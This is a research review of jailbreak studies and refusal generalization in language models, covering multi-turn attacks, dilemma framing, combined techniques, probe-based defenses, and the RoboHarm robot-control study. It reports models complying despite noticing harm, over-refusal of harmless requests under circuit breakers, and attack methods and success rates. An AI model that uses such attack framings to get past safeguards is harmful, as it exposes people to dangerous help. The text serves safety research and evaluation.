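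Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that the test jailbreaks had been designed against models without this training. So had the past-tense attack, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it succeeded 78% of the time on o1-preview, not far below 88% on GPT-4o. Many of o1-preview's answers were less useful to an attacker, however. When the attack succeeded, the model often acknowledged in the summary of its reasoning that the request might be harmful, but answered anyway because the question was historical. As with ActorAttack, reasoning seems to help less with requests that look innocent than with disguised ones. But part of o1-preview's resistance to code could come from a filter that OpenAI had put in front of the o1 models, which blocked 78% of the plain harmful requests and 27% of the past-tense ones.

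In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) ran a later test on six small open models instead of OpenAI's, training them on safety reasoning from stronger models. The models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt that had produced an unsafe one, more than half were safe for many of the prompts. The models' internal states were also closer to those of the original models, before the safety training, when they gave unsafe answers. Choosing the answer furthest from that original state cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, with some loss of accuracy. The safety training seems not to have fully replaced the original behavior.

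### Separating explanation from assistance

*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Chua, Thai and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper on which Ren is fifth of six authors, departs further from the idea that models fail to notice harm. Its attack presents harmful requests as the lesser evil in an ethical dilemma. Chua and colleagues studied two open models by training a probe at each of the successive layers that process text. A probe is a simple classifier, used here to tell harmful requests from harmless ones based on the model's internal activity. In Mistral-7B, the probes flagged nearly all of the dilemmas up to layer 8 but almost none by layer 15, while detection of plain harmful requests stayed at about 90%. Signs of refusal also appeared early and then faded in the words that the middle layers would have produced.

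Chua and colleagues conclude that the models detect harm early and then suppress the signal as they reason about the dilemma. If so, this is a case of competing objectives. But another of their results weakens that reading. Probes trained on early layers of Llama-3.1-8B caught only 9% to 20% of four other kinds of attack, while probes trained on layers 20 to 24 caught 62% to 77%. They suggest that the early probes pick up surface patterns. The early signal may then be a reaction to alarming words that disappears once the model has interpreted the text, and if so, the model failed to recognize the harm.

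Their defense, Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), trains the model to discuss the ethics of a harmful request without giving usable help, and to assist normally with everything else. A small classifier reads layer 12 and produces a score *g* between 0 and 1 for harmful intent. The score controls how strongly a set of added weights affects the later layers:

output = original output + (*g* + *ε*) × safety adjustment,

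where *ε* is an optional minimum. If both *g* and *ε* are zero, the model behaves exactly as it did before. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. PAP and DRA, an attack that disguises its requests, played no part in generating ERR's training data.

| Version | Dilemma attack | PAP | DRA | Harmless requests refused (PHTest) | Harmless requests refused (FalseReject) | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
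| Original | 66% | 20% | 23% | 3% | 42% | 61% | 84.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 13% | 14% | 0% | 58% | 93% | 53% | 84.0% |
| ERR | 1% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 60% | 56% | 86.2% |
| ERR trained on full conversations | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 19% | 51% | 82.4% |

Circuit breakers made the model refuse 93% of the harmless requests in FalseReject, so they look much worse here than in the ActorAttack experiment, which did not measure over-refusal. ERR stopped more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests, especially after training on whole conversations. It also protected the model against two attacks outside its training data, which Ren and colleagues had not shown for their own fine-tuning. However, the refusal figures may make ERR look more helpful than it is, because answering a harmless request with an unhelpful ethical discussion does not count as a refusal.

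The general ability scores show that the safety adjustment does not switch off as fully as the formula allows. MMLU fell by five points with basic ERR and by ten with the conversational version. Mistral-7B's MMLU score rose from 49% to 56% with basic ERR, but its score on HumanEval, a set of harmless programming problems, fell from 66% to 52.4%.

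## What other researchers find on newer models

Ren's two tests include no models newer than 2024, and both rely on attacks designed to get past refusals. A cleaner test would give the same model the same harmful task in different settings, without trickery. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, testing seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both in text and as robot controllers.

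### Refusing in text and refusing in action

Their benchmark, RoboHarm, consists of five tasks for a two-armed robot at a table. In one, following the instruction means stabbing a baby doll. The other four sound like ordinary chores but could cause an accident: heating a can of compressed air, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a lithium power bank into water, and mixing two cleaning products that react dangerously. The instructions contain little or no adversarial wording. In simulation, the refusal rates were:

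| What the model had to do | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Give a user step-by-step instructions | 73% |
| Describe its plan, as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Write code for the robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Move the gripper, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the gripper, with a list of the objects as well | 18% |
| Set the angles of the robot's joints, using camera images | 19% |

Every model refused less once it controlled the robot, and failure to recognize the objects doesn't seem to explain the drop. In text, the request names the compressed-air can, but a model looking through a camera may see only a can. Sun and colleagues gave the gripper-controlling models the same list of objects that the text versions had, and the refusal rate hardly changed. With that list, models refused the can, toaster and power-bank tasks in 172 of 210 samples when describing a plan, but never when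 moving the gripper. The coding result is also evidence against that explanation, because those models had no camera images to misread.

The researchers then ran six of the models on a physical robot. With gripper control, the models refused in 18% of 612 trials, compared with 19% in simulation and 72% in text. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol had refused 76% of them, but neither refused in any of their 201 physical trials. Three models also controlled the joints directly and refused more often, in 41% of 252 trials.

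The physical trials are harder to interpret than the simulated ones. Sun and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models most often failed by misidentifying the object. GPT-6 Sol, for example, took the doll for some kind of bag and did not recognize its human shape. A model cannot refuse a task because of a hazard it has not detected, so some of these failures are failures of vision. The researchers tested the object list only in simulation, so the best evidence that refusal itself failed to carry over comes from there, even though the physical trials are more striking.

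Vision errors don't explain some of the physical failures. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on both cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials and still went ahead in 18 of those 21. In the 174 trials where a model agreed to heat the can, the models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the transcripts, although the same models raise these hazards in text. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that models often have the knowledge they need to refuse but fail to use it. The contrast was sharpest for the doll, which GPT-5.6 Sol refused to stab in every text sample but tried to stab in every simulated trial, given the same list of objects.

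Sun and colleagues regard the results as consistent with mismatched generalization. Another possible explanation is that describing a plan focuses a model on how the task will end, while controlling a robot focuses it on the next movement. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals on the physical robot came partway through a task, and in 11 of those 12 the relevant clue was already readable in the first camera image. Sun and colleagues suggest that models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. If so, the problem resembles losing track of where a conversation is heading, and training on a wider range of harmful examples might help less than training models to keep checking.

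It is also debatable how many of these tasks a model should refuse. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, and both Claude models explained how to do it every time they were asked in plain text. Yet the doll task accounted for 70 of the roughly 110 refusals under gripper control on the physical robot, and about half of the doll refusals made before moving were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. The other four tasks are likely to cause accidents, and a good assistant would warn the user, who may mean no harm. RoboHarm therefore shows that caution learned in text can disappear when a model controls a robot, which is slightly different from Ren's claim about people who want something harmful.

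The number of trials also makes the study look broader than it is. The 612 trials are about 20 repetitions of each combination of model and task, with one wording per task, so they measure behavior on these five tasks fairly precisely but can't show how often models would miss hazards in general. A language model labeled the simulated trials, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 73% to 19%. Sun and colleagues also note that models that suspect a test would probably refuse more than usual.

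### Conversations and repeated attempts

For conversations, there is a simpler explanation than distribution shift: a longer attack has more chances to succeed. In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), Yang and colleagues argue that multi-turn methods are roughly equivalent to retrying single messages. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

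1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An attack that works 20% of the time would then succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time, and at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. A model that is only somewhat unreliable could therefore fail this often even if the conversations were similar to its training data. ActorAttack allowed up to three conversations of five turns for each request.

*MultiBreak* seems to show the opposite. It introduces a set of 10,389 adversarial conversations, each two to six turns long, and compares them with single adversarial messages that another attack method wrote for the same harmful aims. With one try each, the conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by as much as 44.8 percentage points.

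But the comparison favored the conversations in two ways. Each try at a six-turn conversation sends the model six messages, while a single-message attack sends one. The researchers also built the collection by keeping conversations that had already worked on a set of target models. The comparison shows that a well-chosen conversation can beat a single message, but not that it would beat six single messages.

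*MultiBreak* also shows how much retrying a conversation raises the attack success rate. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are the most trustworthy, because the Llama Guard judge agreed well with people on that model's responses. The success rate was 68% with one try, 91% with five and 94% with ten. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success on each try, the rate would have passed 99% by the fifth. Retrying therefore helps an attacker considerably, but some conversations evidently keep failing however often the attacker repeats them.

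In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of search more directly by testing five multi-turn attacks, including ActorAttack, under the same conditions on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the generous setting, each attack followed its original design and could exchange up to 50 messages with the model. In the limited setting, each attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing. They also calculated a stricter success rate that required three judge models to agree. The table compares ActorAttack with Crescendo, the older method Ren and colleagues used as a baseline.

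| Attack and model | Generous budget | Limited budget | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack, GPT-4o | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| ActorAttack, GPT-5 | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| ActorAttack, Llama-3-70B | 59.8% | 23.9% | 17.6% |
| ActorAttack, Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 25.2% | 18.9% |
| Crescendo, GPT-4o | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| Crescendo, GPT-5 | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Crescendo, Llama-3-70B | 72.3% | 73.0% | 63.5% |
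| Crescendo, Llama-3-8B | 61.0% | 57.9% | 45.9% |

ActorAttack's success rate fell by more than half on every model when its budget was reduced. In Ren and colleagues' paper, ActorAttack beat Crescendo on all six models, but here Crescendo did better on three of the four models even with the larger budget, and on all four with the smaller one. Much of ActorAttack's strength apparently came from being able to abandon one actor and try another.

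Crescendo's results don't fit the retrying explanation well, though. It did almost as well under the tighter budget, so it doesn't depend on a long search. Zhang and colleagues swapped parts of the attacks one at a time and found that the way an attack writes its messages mattered most. Crescendo writes each message in response to the conversation so far, whereas ActorAttack plans its questions in advance. The researchers suggest that using the model's replies may make the difference. In another experiment, repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy eventually did about as well as a method that planned a different strategy for each run, so retrying can replace some of the variety that researchers design into an attack.

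These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compare conversations with repeated single messages, *MultiBreak* compares one conversation with one message, and *MT-JailBench* compares conversations with each other. An experiment that could settle the question would give a single-message attack and a conversational attack the same number of messages to the same model, with the same judge and with requests chosen before anyone knew which attack would work. Without it, we don't know whether models are especially vulnerable in conversation. Crescendo's success within ten exchanges is the best evidence that they are. ActorAttack is a poor example because its success depends on its budget.

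If Yang and colleagues are right, Ren's practical warning still holds, but for a different reason. Models would refuse unreliably even on single messages, and conversations would mostly give an attacker more chances to exploit that. Developers would gain more from making refusals consistent than from adding conversations to the training data.

### Combining familiar attacks

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) examined whether a model that resists individual attacks also resists them in combination. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model whose training, they write, included deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about safety rules. They prepared ten requests in each of seven categories of harm and combined up to three known techniques for framing or complicating a request. The attack success rate rose from 14.3% with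 one technique to 71.4% with all three.

Shida and colleagues call this empirical support for mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to handle each technique but not the combinations, which are too numerous for any training set to cover. The idea is plausible, but the experiment is small. The rates correspond to success in one and five of seven categories, and the comparison of combinations reports only one of the three techniques by itself. One pair of techniques already reached 71.4%, and adding the third did not raise the rate.

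They also suggest a different mechanism from mismatched generalization, in which several demanding tasks at once leave the model with too little capacity to reason about safety. In that case, even familiar inputs could cause the failure if they were demanding enough. They did not measure how much of the model's capacity the tasks used or compare unfamiliar combinations with equally demanding familiar ones, so the result fits both explanations.

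### Refusals and the filters around them

Tests of commercial products are harder to interpret because products have safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against misuse: the model's trained refusals, classifiers that screen for harmful use, and later detection of abusive users. Ren's argument concerns only the refusals. If a share *a* of attacks get past the refusals, and the classifiers miss a share *b* of those, the attacker receives a harmful answer in *a* × *b* of attacks. A company can lower that share by improving the classifiers, even if the model's refusals generalize no better than before.

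According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available and has additional safeguards against risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those areas and is limited to vetted users. If outside testers find Fable harder to misuse, that is evidence about its safeguards, not about how well the model's refusals generalize.

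The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the most encouraging figures on safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. In a talk the same month, AISI's Xander Davies said the time required had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. But the improvement applied only to certain kinds of request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

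AISI had also found weaknesses in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended ones. These results cannot show how much of the extra effort came from better refusals and how much from filters. Davies also found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Some of that gap may come from filters, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

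Davies's most relevant finding for Ren's argument is that scores on capability benchmarks were only weakly related to resistance to jailbreaks, accounting for about 10% of the variation (*R*² = 0.097). Davies attributes the safety gains to engineering investment rather than greater intelligence. This supports the fifth step of the argument, that capability does not close the gap by itself. It is less informative about the effect of scale when safety training stays the same, because companies differ in safety spending as well as in model capability.

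OpenAI's recent tests give the strongest evidence that models themselves are getting better at refusing, because the company ran the tests without its production filters. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models that had tried to break earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do worse.

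The multi-turn test is more convincing. OpenAI used automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies, kept them out of training and describes them as "quite different" from the attackers it trained against. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts, so the test directly accounts for retrying. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors. Bao Yilong (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the GPT-6 release, adds that GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts tested. So training against some attackers improved resistance to others, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Ren's argument. However, the attackers all came from OpenAI's own red-teaming and may have had more in common than outside attackers would.

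The gains have not been steady. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its next models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which led the company to adjust when they refuse high-risk requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model improved on its predecessor in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. It also helped with legitimate and dual-use security work at the highest rate, so the low refusal rate may reflect a shift in the balance between refusing and helping rather than a failure to generalize.

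Differences between companies are larger still. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a worst-case safety score of 82% under attack, compared with 12% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. It also found that the models often resisted fixed jailbreak templates but were highly susceptible to adaptive multi-turn attacks such as *X-Teaming*'s. Ren would predict roughly this pattern, because developers can train against known templates, but an attack that changes with each reply is harder to anticipate.

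GPT-6 Sol's refusals improved but remained brittle. It resisted adaptive attacks in conversation better than its predecessor, but it refused none of its trials on the physical robot. Poor vision explains some of those failures, but in simulation no model refused the can, toaster or power-bank tasks, even when the objects were named. OpenAI's held-out attackers used new strategies, but they still worked by talking to the model. Refusal carried over much less well to the robot, where the model had to do a different kind of task.
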